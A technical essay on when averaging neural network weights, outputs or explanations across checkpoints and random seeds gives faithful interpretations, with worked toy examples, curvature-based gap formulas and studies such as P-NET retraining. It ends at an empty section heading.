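# Averaging neural network weights over training and random initialisations: what the average reveals and when it misleads

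## What can be averaged in trained networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps. When the same network is trained twice from different random weights, the two results usually have different final weights, and explanations of their decisions often differ too, even when their predictions are about equally good. Instead of choosing one copy to study, some researchers average over several points in one training run, or over many runs, and interpret the average. They may average weights, internal activity, predictions or explanations, and these four averages can give very different results.

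### Weights, training and random seeds

The function f(x; θ) gives a network's output on an input x, where θ is the list of all the network's weights. The input might be the pixels of a photograph and the output a score for each possible label. Layers of hidden neurons lie between the input and the output. A hidden neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and, in most networks, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations that an input produces in a layer are that layer's representation of the input.

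The loss L(θ) measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples, for instance as the mean squared difference between output and correct answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, so each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − γ ∇L(θₜ₋₁)

The learning rate γ sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent. The sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … is the training trajectory, and a saved copy of all the weights at one step is a checkpoint.

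The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* (Wortsman, Horton and colleagues, 2021) separates these choices into two kinds by writing the trained weights as Train(θ₀, ξ), where θ₀ is the starting weights and ξ is the randomness of training itself, such as the order of the batches. A new seed normally changes both, but an experimenter can hold one fixed and vary the other.

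Averaging over the steps of one run combines checkpoints that share θ₀ and ξ. Late checkpoints tend to lie close together, and stochastic weight averaging, a common training technique, relies on this. Averaging over independent runs combines networks with the same architecture, data and settings but different starting weights. Fort and colleagues (2019) measured the weight vectors of such networks and found them close to perpendicular, a result that Wortsman and colleagues build on.

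The literature uses the word "independent" loosely. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) applies it to fine-tuning runs, which all start from one network already trained on a large dataset and train it further on a new task. These runs differ in settings and batch order but share their starting weights, so they fall between the two cases. Success in averaging them is therefore only weak evidence that networks trained separately from scratch can be averaged.

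### Weights, representations, outputs and explanations

Suppose there are k trained networks, now with θ₁ to θₖ standing for their final weights. The weight average is a single network whose every weight is the mean of the corresponding weights:

f(x; (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k)

The output average, or ensemble, runs every network on the input and takes the mean of what comes out:

[f(x; θ₁) + … + f(x; θₖ)]/k

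The two formulas differ only in whether they average before or after applying f. The weight average requires one forward pass per input, while the output average requires k.

Averaging networks' outputs can mean averaging either their raw scores, called logits, or their probabilities. A classifier usually produces logits first and then converts them into probabilities with a nonlinear function, so the two averages generally differ. If two networks that choose between two labels give one label probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the mean probability is 0.745, but averaging their logits and then converting gives about 0.91. *Model soups* averages logits in its ensembles, and other work averages probabilities.

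A representation average is the mean of the activations that the same input produces in the same layer of several networks. An explanation average is the mean of explanations computed separately for each network, such as feature importances, which score how much each input feature, word or pixel contributes to a prediction. Neither average is a network. The averaged activations may not occur in any network, and it is unclear which object an averaged explanation explains.

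The weight average is always a network that runs, but it may not be a sensible summary of the networks averaged. In *On Defining Neural Averaging*, Lee and Ngo (2025) ask what it could mean to average networks, and they recast the weight average as the solution to an optimisation problem. Gradient descent takes one step for each network, using half the squared distance to that network as the loss and learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and ends exactly at the mean. The weight average is therefore the point in weight space with the smallest total squared distance to the networks, a criterion that ignores what they compute. Lee and Ngo expect it to work well when the networks lie in one bowl-shaped region of low loss, and poorly when they come from scattered regions.

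### A network with two weights

The smallest example that shows the trouble has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The hidden neuron multiplies the input by a, the output multiplies the result by b, and there is no bent function in between:

f(x) = abx

Suppose one run ends at (a, b) = (1, 4) and another at (4, 1). Both compute 4x, so no test on inputs and outputs could tell them apart. We can use the slope of the output with respect to x, a simple kind of feature importance, as the explanation.

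| Object | First run | Second run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (a, b) | (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Representation ax | x | 4x | 2.5x |
| Output abx | 4x | 4x | 4x |
| Explanation (slope) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean output is 4x, as it should be, but the network with the mean weights computes 2.5 × 2.5 × x = 6.25x, a function that neither run learned. Interpreting the weight average would therefore give a slope of 6.25, rather than the 4 obtained by explaining each network and then averaging. The mean representation, 2.5x, is also not enough by itself to recover 4x, because that would take an output weight of 1.6, which neither the two networks nor their weight average has.

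Both runs trained successfully. They ended with different weights that compute the same function, and the average of those weights need not compute it. Larger networks have many more such equivalent sets of weights, including those produced by swapping hidden neurons.

### How large the gap is

A short calculation gives the size of the discrepancy in general. Let θ̄ be the mean of the weights and Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ the deviation of network i from it. Near the mean, the output of each network is approximately

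f(θᵢ) ≈ f(θ̄) + ∇f·Δᵢ + ½ ΔᵢᵀHΔᵢ

where ∇f and H are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, both taken at θ̄. Now average over the networks. The deviations sum to zero, so the middle term disappears, and what remains is

mean output − output of the mean weights ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights, the mean of ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. H measures how the function curves, and Σ measures how far the networks spread in each direction.

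In the two-weight example, H has zeros on its diagonal, because f is linear in a and in b separately, and x in the other two places. The deviations are (−1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), so each weight has variance 2.25 and their covariance is −2.25 (both computed by dividing by two, the number of networks, rather than by one). The diagonal entries of HΣ are both −2.25x, and half their sum is −2.25x. This equals 4x − 6.25x exactly, because all third and higher derivatives of abx with respect to the weights are zero.

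In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues derive an equivalent form for two networks. If δ = θ₂ − θ₁ and α is the second network's share of the mixture, the gap is approximately α(1 − α)/2 · δᵀHδ. Setting α = ½ and δ = (3, −3) gives ⅛ × (−18x), again −2.25x. Their exact version replaces the curvature at one point with a weighted integral of the curvature along the whole line between the networks. Only the exact version is safe for networks that lie far apart, because the curvature at the mean may be very different from the curvature elsewhere.

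The gap between the output average and the weight average is small if the networks are close together. The weights (2, 2) and (1.6, 2.5) also both compute 4x, and their mean, (1.8, 2.25), computes 4.05x, an error of 0.05 compared with 2.25 for the distant pair. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) state in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* that the predictions of nearby networks differ roughly in proportion to the distance between their weights, while the gap shrinks with the square of that distance. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves the same bound for networks from any mixture of training procedures and extends it to the loss. The bound also holds for independent runs, but the squared distance between them is so large that it guarantees very little.

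Izmailov and colleagues also measured the gap between averaging weights and averaging outputs, using 100-label image classifiers collected along one training trajectory. Consecutive networks agreed on the label for at most 87.33% of test images. The weight average and the output average agreed on 95.26%, which is close enough for many uses.

The gap also vanishes if the output is linear in the weights over the region where the networks lie, because H is then zero. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, consider two training runs that split after a shared start. If the gradient of the output with respect to the weights stops changing after the split, the two averages nearly coincide. In their experiment with a small image classifier, weight averaging began to work at about the point in training where these gradients stabilised. But some gradients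 kept changing, so Jeffares and colleagues conclude that this mechanism cannot fully explain why weight averaging works.

Neither condition holds for ordinary networks trained separately from scratch. Averaging the outputs of two such networks is usually more accurate than using either one alone, because they make different errors. *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* summarises earlier experiments in which averaging the weights gave a network that did no better than an untrained one.

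Averaging networks' weights and averaging their outputs give different predictors, even where both methods work. *Model soups* reports an experiment with 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the output average was the most accurate at 81.19%, followed by the best single copy at 80.38% and the plain weight average at 79.97%. On five test sets with unfamiliar kinds of images, the weight average was the most accurate at 51.45%, followed by the output average at 50.77% and the best copy at 47.83%.

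### Loss barriers

The output gap concerns one input at a time. To judge whether two networks can be averaged at all, researchers usually look at the loss along the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the largest excess of that loss over the value interpolated from the two ends:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α from 0 to 1 of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }

This definition of the barrier appears in *Manifold Metric* (2024), which credits it to Entezari and colleagues (2021). Two networks are linearly connected if their barrier is near zero. In practice, "near" needs a threshold, and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) gives the usual one, which is the sampling noise expected when estimating the loss from a finite set of examples. The same paper notes that the excess loss is typically largest at α = ½, the plain average of the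 two networks.

In the two-weight example, the network at position α on the line computes [4 + 9α(1 − α)]x. Suppose the correct answer is 4x, the loss is squared error and the inputs have a mean square of 1. Then both ends have zero loss and the midpoint has a loss of 2.25², or about 5.06. The barrier between the two networks is therefore about 5.06, even though both compute exactly 4x.

To calculate the barrier, some papers subtract the plain mean of the two end losses instead of the interpolated value. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks whose losses are about equal, so the choice hardly matters there, but it does matter when the end losses differ. If the loss falls evenly from 1.0 at one end to 0.2 at the other, the interpolated definition gives a barrier of zero, while subtracting the mean gives 0.4.

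A low barrier means only that the networks on the line have a loss not much higher than the losses at its ends would suggest. They may still reach their answers in different ways.

### Stability and faithfulness

Interpretations need standards of their own. Stability is how closely interpretations agree when only the random seed changes. One way to measure it is to train several networks with different seeds, compute an explanation E(θ) for each, and average a similarity score, such as a correlation, over all pairs:

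stability = mean over pairs i < j of sim(E(θᵢ), E(θⱼ))

Faithfulness is how well an interpretation describes what a given network computes. Measuring it takes experiments on that network. If an explanation is faithful, changing a feature with a high score should change the output, and changing a feature with a score of zero should not.

An explanation method can be highly stable without being faithful. For example, a method that always gives the first feature a score of 1 and every other feature a score of 0 is perfectly stable, because its explanations are identical across all seeds. But for a network that ignores the first feature, the explanation is entirely wrong.

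Averaging importance scores can give a result that is wrong for every network in the average, even when each score is correct for its own network. This can happen when two features always have the same value in the training data. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the correct answer is twice the features' common value. Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts because x₁ = x₂, so a run that starts at (1, −1) ends at (2, 0), and a run that starts at (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2). Both networks fit the data perfectly, but the first uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂. Their importance scores, (2, 0) and (0, 2), correctly reflect this. The mean score, (1, 1), correctly describes the average of the two outputs, x₁ + x₂, but is wrong about both networks.

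## The case for interpreting an average

The reasons for interpreting an average, even though it can misdescribe every network behind it, form an argument with four premises:

1. Training on the same data can end in many different networks with about equal loss.
2. Interpretations of these networks differ.
3. The question concerns the task, the data or the training procedure, and not one particular network.
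4. Averaging over the networks keeps what they share and cancels what is accidental.

If all four premises hold, an interpretation of a single network reflects both the answer and the accidents of its random seed, so an average should be a better guide. The argument leaves open whether to average weights, representations, outputs or explanations, and the last premise is much harder to satisfy for weights than for the other three.

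### Many networks with equal loss

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data (new examples from the same source as the training data). Its simplest example is a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. The network with two identical features is such a case, because any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit the data perfectly.

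Networks with equal loss can compute the same function or different ones. The two-weight networks (1, 4) and (4, 1) differ only in their weights, but a network that uses only x₁ computes a different function from one that uses only x₂. If the features differ after deployment, say x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the network that uses x₁ outputs 2 and the other outputs 0.

This divergence in behaviour worries D'Amour and colleagues. They looked for it with stress tests, which measure, for example, accuracy on a subgroup of patients or on deliberately corrupted images. They tested networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In all these areas, networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their stress-test results varied. The first premise therefore has good support, at least for the kinds of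 network in use in 2020.

However, averaging over seeds does not remove flaws that all the networks share. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the labels, so most runs would probably learn to use them.

### A trained network as one random draw

Bayesian statistics describes this multiplicity with a probability distribution over weights. It starts from a prior p(θ), which says how plausible each set of weights is before any data arrive, and the data turn the prior into a posterior:

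p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) · exp(−n L(θ))

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the mean loss, where the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Weights with a low loss get a high posterior probability. If many sets of weights have a low loss, the posterior spreads over all of them, and a trained network resembles one draw from it.

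The resemblance is loose because a run's final weights also depend on its starting weights and learning rate. The distribution of trained networks over random seeds, q(θ), therefore generally differs from the posterior.

To make a prediction, a Bayesian averages the networks' predicted probabilities, weighting each network by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

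Averaging the outputs of k independent runs roughly approximates this integral with k draws. The formula does not support averaging θ first and then predicting.

The posterior mean can be a useless network. In f(x) = abx, changing the signs of both a and b leaves the output unchanged. If the prior is symmetric about zero, (a, b) and (−a, −b) are equally probable, so the posterior mean is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input. Larger networks have a similar problem because their hidden neurons can be swapped. If the prior treats all neurons in a layer alike, swapping two of them does not change the posterior, so they all have the same mean weights. A layer of identical neurons can do no more than a single neuron. The same reasoning applies to q(θ) in an ordinary fully connected network, whose random initialisation also treats the neurons alike. Adding more independent runs to a plain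 weight average therefore brings it closer to this degenerate network.

*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) shows the duplication in networks with two hidden neurons. The posterior over their output weights, estimated from 10,000 checkpoints, has two copies of its main peak because the two neurons can swap roles. Mean-field variational inference, a standard way to approximate the posterior, gives each weight an independent distribution and can put probability on the region between equivalent peaks. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) avoids this by averaging the approximating distribution over all reorderings of the neurons, which gave better predictions in its experiments. This keeps all the peaks because it averages probabilities, whereas averaging the weights reduces them to one point.

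Apart from symmetry, whether a mean works depends on the shape of the solution set and on which part of it training reaches. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2025) reviews results on the perceptron, a network with no hidden neurons to swap. Its weights lie on a sphere, and it has to classify each training pattern with a margin of at least κ. For κ ≥ 0 the solutions form a convex set, so the mean of any two solutions, rescaled to the sphere, is another solution. A negative κ tolerates some misclassification, and the set is no longer convex. If there are few patterns relative to weights, the set is star-shaped. Typical solutions are near the tips, and the shortest path between two of them passes through weights that violate some of the constraints. The shortest path from a solution in a small central region to any other solution satisfies all the constraints.

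### Retraining P-NET fifty times

One of the clearest tests of the claim that interpretations differ between runs comes from cancer biology. P-NET is a neural network that uses a prostate tumour's genetic changes to predict whether the cancer has spread. Its hidden nodes stand for 9,229 genes and 3,073 biological pathways, and they are connected only where existing knowledge links them. DeepLIFT gives each node an importance score, and the biologists interpret high-scoring nodes as genes or pathways that matter for metastasis. The design makes runs easy to compare because each gene's node is in the same place in every run.

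Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, reproduced the published network with its original seeds. They then retrained it 50 times on the same 1,013 patients, changing only the seeds, and the new networks predicted about as well as the original. Many nodes kept similar scores, but a substantial number of the original scores differed from those of the retrained networks. In layers 5 and 6, the published network's most important node ranked only second in the retrained networks. The seed has no biological meaning, so there is no reason to prefer the published scores over the others.

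The spread was much wider in DTox, a related network that predicts the toxicity of chemical compounds. Correlations between the node importance scores of retrained copies ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. At the lower end, two copies have almost exactly opposite patterns of importance across the nodes, and the mean of their scores would be a poor guide to either.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny also asked how much of P-NET's importance scores came from the network's wiring. In one control, they altered the inputs so that every gene predicted the outcome perfectly. The same nodes still scored much higher than others across 50 retrainings. In another control, they shuffled the outcome labels, leaving nothing real to learn. The scores were again reproducible, about as large as those from the true labels, and correlated with them at 0.48. Nodes with access to more of the network tended to score higher regardless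 of the data.

To correct for this, they averaged each node's scores over the replicates and subtracted its average under shuffled labels. Of the genes they discuss, the androgen receptor gene AR and the gene MDM4 kept positive scores, which agrees with earlier laboratory evidence. TP53, a gene with many functions, had a negative score because its average was higher under shuffled labels, not because of changes of seed. The correction also made the results more specific to each disease. When they trained P-NET on four types of cancer, the correlations between cancers were 0.55 to 0.83 for the raw scores and −0.02 to 0.47 for the corrected scores.

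The paper concludes that averaged interpretations are more reliable than individual ones. This is right in the sense that they depend less on the seed. However, the paper had no known correct ranking to compare the averages with. Averaging fifty runs does not remove a bias they all share, and the paper's own controls show how a reproducible score can be an artefact.

Some networks vary less than P-NET, and others vary more. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) compares explanations across three seeds for each of two models that predict which molecular fragments an immune cell's receptor recognises, and finds them similar. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports an experiment with vision transformers, a common type of image network, in which three seeds on the same data distribution gave three different kinds of result, which it calls aligned,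 inverted and unexplainable. Three seeds are too few to show how common any outcome is, but the contrast between the papers shows that the second premise needs checking for each architecture and task.

### Variation that does not come from seeds

A difference between two interpretations need not come from a difference between two networks. Explanation methods often have random parts of their own, and they depend on the inputs chosen for analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) therefore separates disagreement between equally good models from disagreement between methods, and both from the variation of one method when it runs again on the same query. (SHAP is a widely used method that divides a prediction among the input features.)

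*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) isolates the effect of the random seed well. It fine-tunes a text classifier 200 times with the same settings, keeps the models whose accuracies do not differ significantly, and explains only texts on which they all predict the same label. The explanation method is deterministic, so any remaining difference between explanations of the same text must come from the models.

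Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, do the reverse: they hold the networks fixed and vary the analysis. They study circuits, small sub-networks that supposedly produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned. To score a connection, the analyst replaces the signal it carries for an input x with the signal it would carry for an altered input x′, and measures how much the output changes:

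S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Mₑ is the signal on connection e, and Y is a measure of the output, such as how strongly the model favours the right answer. The analyst averages these scores over many inputs and keeps the connections with the largest effects. The final circuit is therefore an estimate from a sample and should come with a margin of error.

Their experiments used three published language models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. They measured the agreement between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections.

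| What changed | Mean agreement between circuits |
|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same inputs | 0.561 |
| New inputs from the same generator | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

The circuit also depended on the method's settings. In the instruction-following Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose agreement with the median circuit was only 0.086. Changing how strongly the altered input differed from the original also changed the circuit. Méloux and colleagues never retrained a model, so their results are not direct evidence of whether independent training runs learn different circuits. The results do show that two retrained networks could appear to have different circuits even if they had learned the same one.

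The two kinds of variation add up. If E is an importance score that depends on the network θ and on the sample s of inputs used to analyse it, then

Var(E) = Var over θ of (mean over s of E) + mean over θ of (Var over s of E)

The first term is real variation between networks, and the second is sampling noise in the analysis. Analysing more inputs reduces the noise without retraining, so it takes much less compute than adding seeds. Only the remaining variation is a reason to average over seeds.

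Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability of estimates from non-identifiability, where several incompatible circuits would satisfy the same criteria even with unlimited data. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it. If a single network's circuit is not identifiable, averaging over more samples or seeds will not show which circuit is right.

### Questions about one network and about a procedure

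Suppose a hospital has deployed one network, with weights θ\*, and an auditor wants to know what it relies on. The auditor needs E(θ\*), the interpretation of that network. A mean over 50 retrainings describes what such networks usually do, and the deployed one may be an exception. Say it is the network with weights (2, 0) in the example with two identical features. An auditor who trusted the mean importance would then expect an error in the first feature to do half as much damage as it really does.

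Rare faults make the mismatch worse. If one run in a hundred learns a dangerous mechanism and scores 1, while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.01, but the auditor needs to know whether the deployed network is that one run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of studying a network's internal mechanisms for safety as evaluating, predicting and controlling its behaviour. For a deployed system, that means studying the mechanisms of the network people are using, so the third premise is false for this kind of audit.

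The same goes for someone who wants to know how to change a model's decision about them. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that the features a person would need to change can depend on which of several equally accurate models is in use. The paper compares families of models rather than seeds, but in both cases advice that is correct on average may not work on the model that made the decision.

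A biologist using P-NET, by contrast, wants to know which genes are involved in metastasis, and the network is only a tool for finding out. A result that disappears with a new seed is of no use to her, and E(θ\*) for the published network has no special status. The mean of E(θ) over q(θ) is closer to what she wants. But that mean describes what this architecture finds in these data, so she needs controls such as shuffled labels before she can draw conclusions about tumours.

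Questions about training itself often call for the whole distribution of trained networks rather than its mean. In *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) studied networks that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. They generated the weights with a second network, called a hypernetwork, and repeated the experiment with 33 seeds. The networks fell roughly into three groups, each with its own algorithm. One algorithm gives each number two hidden neurons, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. Another gives each number a single neuron and corrects the total with the remaining neurons. The third approximates the sum with randomly oriented curves. A useful answer to "what does this procedure learn?" would list these algorithms and how often each occurs, rather than describe their mean, which was not among the algorithms found.

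Some auditors ask about the training procedure itself. A company that retrains its model every month may want to know what the next version is likely to rely on, and an average over seeds is relevant evidence for that. The company would still have to inspect each version it releases.

### What averaging has to achieve

The fourth premise is easy to confuse with a fact of elementary statistics. Any interpretation that consists of numbers can be written as

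E(θᵢ) = C + Aᵢ

where C is the mean over all seeds and Aᵢ is the deviation of run i. The deviations have mean zero by definition. For k independent runs, the standard deviation of their average is the standard deviation of a single run divided by √k, so 50 runs reduce it by a factor of about 7. This is true for almost any score, including a meaningless one. The premise makes the further claim that C describes something the networks have in common.

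An average over networks can be interpreted only if the numbers being averaged refer to the same thing in every network. Input features meet this condition, and so do P-NET's nodes, which keep their biological labels. A hidden neuron at a given position in an ordinary network does not, because its role can change from run to run.

The networks must also share one interpretation. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) tests averaging when they may not. In the main experiment, Bensmail fitted 10,000 linear classifiers to tell tumours from normal tissue, varying the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but their top-ranked genes differed. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for the strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 splits of the data, but never for the weakly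 penalised models. Bensmail then simulated 50 reports in which researchers average explanations over a conventional range of penalties and list the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of them.

Those models differed in their settings, so the result is only an analogy for averaging over seeds. But Bensmail also trained a deep network on the same data with different seeds. Most runs gave explanations in the same direction, while a minority gave the reverse. Runs of gradient-boosted trees concentrated on one explanation. Averaging is much easier to defend for the trees, but distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the individual explanations first.

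In the same paper, Bensmail also checks the average by finding the single model that contains the largest share of the averaged list. When Bensmail refitted a published biomarker workflow on 20 resamples of its patients, the closest refit contained 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene on the list appeared in all 20 refits. A more cautious summary, which Bensmail credits to Laberge and colleagues (2023), keeps only statements about importance that hold for every sufficiently good model. For the networks with importances (2, 0) and (0, 2), this summary would leave the two features unranked, whereas their mean importances are equal.

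Interpreting an average also requires that what the networks share comes from the subject being studied. P-NET's wiring bias was common to all its runs, so it survived averaging just as a real biological signal would. Varying the seed cannot separate the two, so the evidence must include a control that removes the signal but keeps the bias.

With a weight average, the analyst interprets the mean network instead of averaging the interpretations of the individual networks. For any smooth importance score, the gap between the two results is approximately ½ tr(HΣ), as it was for outputs, except that H now holds the second derivatives of the score. A low loss at the mean does not guarantee that this gap is small. To justify interpreting a weight average, the analyst therefore has to compare its interpretation with those of the networks that went into it, as well as test whether the averaged network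 works.

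## Averaging weights along one training run

Weight averaging is safest within a single training run. Late checkpoints have similar weights, and a hidden neuron usually keeps its position and much of its role from one to the next, so averaging rarely mixes neurons with different roles, a problem that spoils averages of separate runs. The checkpoints still differ, partly because random batches make the weights fluctuate and partly because the network may still be learning. Averaging removes much of the random fluctuation but also blurs any changes due to learning.

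### Three averaging rules

The oldest rule is Polyak–Ruppert averaging, which Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, trace to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. It takes the plain mean of the weights at every step so far, and a running update computes this without storing them all:

θ̄ₜ = θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (θₜ − θ̄ₜ₋₁)/t

Averaging does not affect training, because the next step does not use the average. Its original purpose was to improve accuracy. With noisy gradients and a constant learning rate, the weights never settle at a minimum. Shrinking the learning rate makes them settle, but the best schedule depends on the curvature of the loss, which is unknown in advance and differs between directions in weight space. Averaging reaches the same accuracy and does not require knowing the curvature.

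The exponential moving average gives old weights less and less influence. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) states the rule as

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

where β is between 0 and 1, and usually close to 1. The weights from k steps ago count for (1 − β)βᵏ, so the poor networks of early training drop out without anyone having to choose a starting point. The survey contrasts the classical literature, which was mostly about statistical efficiency, with modern machine learning, which uses averages for steadier training and better results on new data.

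Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging in 2018. They start from a network that is already largely trained and keep the learning rate constant or cyclical, so that the weights go on moving around a region of low loss. At regular intervals they add the current weights θ to an average of the n checkpoints collected so far:

θ̄ ← (nθ̄ + θ)/(n + 1)

This is Polyak–Ruppert averaging on a sparse set of late checkpoints, but with a different motive. Izmailov and colleagues found that the checkpoints tended to lie near the edge of a broad low-loss region, while their average lay nearer the centre, and they argued that central points do better on new data. In *Neural Networks with Late-Phase Weights*, von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Over five seeds, mean accuracy rose from 96.16% to 96.48%.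 The standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.12 to 0.04 percentage points, though five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A later variant, aggressive stochastic weight averaging, averages much more often to make explanations less dependent on the seed.

### What the average estimates near a minimum

A single weight w with loss ½hw² is enough to show what an average can recover. The minimum is at w = 0, and h is the curvature. Each gradient comes with random noise ξ of mean zero and variance σ², independent from step to step, so the update is

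wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − γ(hwₜ₋₁ + ξₜ) = (1 − γh)wₜ₋₁ − γξₜ

Von Oswald and colleagues use a version of this noisy quadratic with many weights as a simplified model of late training.

After many steps the variance V of w stops changing. It must then satisfy V = (1 − γh)²V + γ²σ², which gives

V = γσ²/(h(2 − γh))

This is the variance of a single iterate, meaning the weight at one step. For the average over T steps, add up the update rule from the first step to the last. The intermediate values cancel on the left-hand side, and rearranging leaves

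mean of w = −(mean of ξ)/h + (start − end)/(γhT)

where "start" and "end" are the first and last values of w. The first term has variance σ²/(h²T). The second depends on where the run began and ended, and becomes negligible in a long enough run.

With h = 1, γ = 0.1, σ = 1 and T = 1,000, the variance is 0.053 for a single iterate and about 0.001 for the average. Averaging reduces the typical distance from the minimum from 0.23 to 0.03. An exponential average with β = 0.999 has a slightly lower variance of about 0.0005, similar to that of a plain average of 2,000 steps.

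Polyak and Ruppert's idea is appealing because the variance σ²/(h²T) does not depend on the learning rate. A learning rate of 1/(ht) at step t would give the same variance without averaging, since the last iterate would equal −(mean of ξ)/h. But that schedule requires knowing h, and a network has a different h in every direction. Averaging works for all sufficiently steep directions at once.

Developers often average a few saved checkpoints instead of the weights from every step. *Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for this case. If N checkpoints are far enough apart to be nearly independent, averaging them divides the variance of a single iterate by about N. In the example, the average of ten checkpoints spaced 100 steps apart would therefore have a variance of 0.0053, about five times that of the average over all 1,000 steps.

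If the bowl is lopsided, the average does not settle exactly at the minimum. Suppose the gradient is hw + ½cw² with c > 0, so the loss rises more steeply on the positive side. Once the distribution of w has settled, the gradient averaged over the visited weights must be zero, though the gradient at the average weight need not be. The mean of w is therefore approximately −cV/(2h), or −0.026 for c = 1 and the other values above. A smaller learning rate reduces this offset because it reduces V, but longer averaging does not remove it. The offset is towards the flatter side, which is consistent with Izmailov and colleagues' picture of averages in wide regions.

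### Flat directions

If h is 0.001 and everything else stays the same, the effect of the weight's starting point fades over roughly 1/(γh) = 10,000 steps instead of 10. A 1,000-step average then covers only a tenth of that time.

| Learning rate 0.1, noise variance 1 | Steep (h = 1) | Flat (h = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation time | 10 steps | 10,000 steps |
| Variance of one iterate, once settled | 0.053 | 50 |
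| Variance of a 1,000-step average, from a settled start | 0.001 | 48 |
| Share of the starting distance left after 1,000 steps | almost 0% | 90% |
| Share left in the average of those steps | 1% | 95% |

Averaging reduces the variance by a factor of about 53 in the steep direction, but by only 3% in the flat one. The formula σ²/(h²T) does not yet apply in the flat direction, where it would give a variance of 1,000, twenty times that of a single iterate. If the run starts away from the minimum, the average is further from it in the flat direction than the last iterate is.

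Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, derive a correction for the slow start in a continuous-time version of the same model. It adds (end − start)/(γhT) to the average, which cancels the second term in the formula for the mean. They also show that no other unbiased estimate computed from the run can have a smaller expected squared error. But in the flat direction the corrected estimate has the full variance of 1,000, or a typical error of 32. So without a further assumption about where the minimum is, 1,000 steps do not contain enough information to locate it along a flat direction.

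Block and Zhang's practical method replaces the unknown curvature with a correction that shrinks over time. It outperformed both ordinary training and exponential averaging when they fine-tuned language models. A model can predict better without accurate weights in flat directions, because errors there add little loss. A weight 7 away from the minimum where the curvature h is 0.001 adds about as much loss as a weight 0.22 away where h is 1.

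The example assumes equal gradient noise in both directions, but the noise may not be equal in real networks. In one of von Oswald and colleagues' simulations, the noise variance is proportional to the curvature. Single iterates then have a variance of about 0.05 in every direction. The flat direction still takes 10,000 steps to relax, so a short average depends on the starting point.

Flat directions can matter a great deal for interpretation. In the earlier network with two identical features, training never changes the difference between the two weights, so a run that starts at (1, −1) has a difference of 2 at every step and in every average. The average accurately estimates the weights' sum, but its information about which feature the network uses comes only from the starting weights.

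### A network that is still learning

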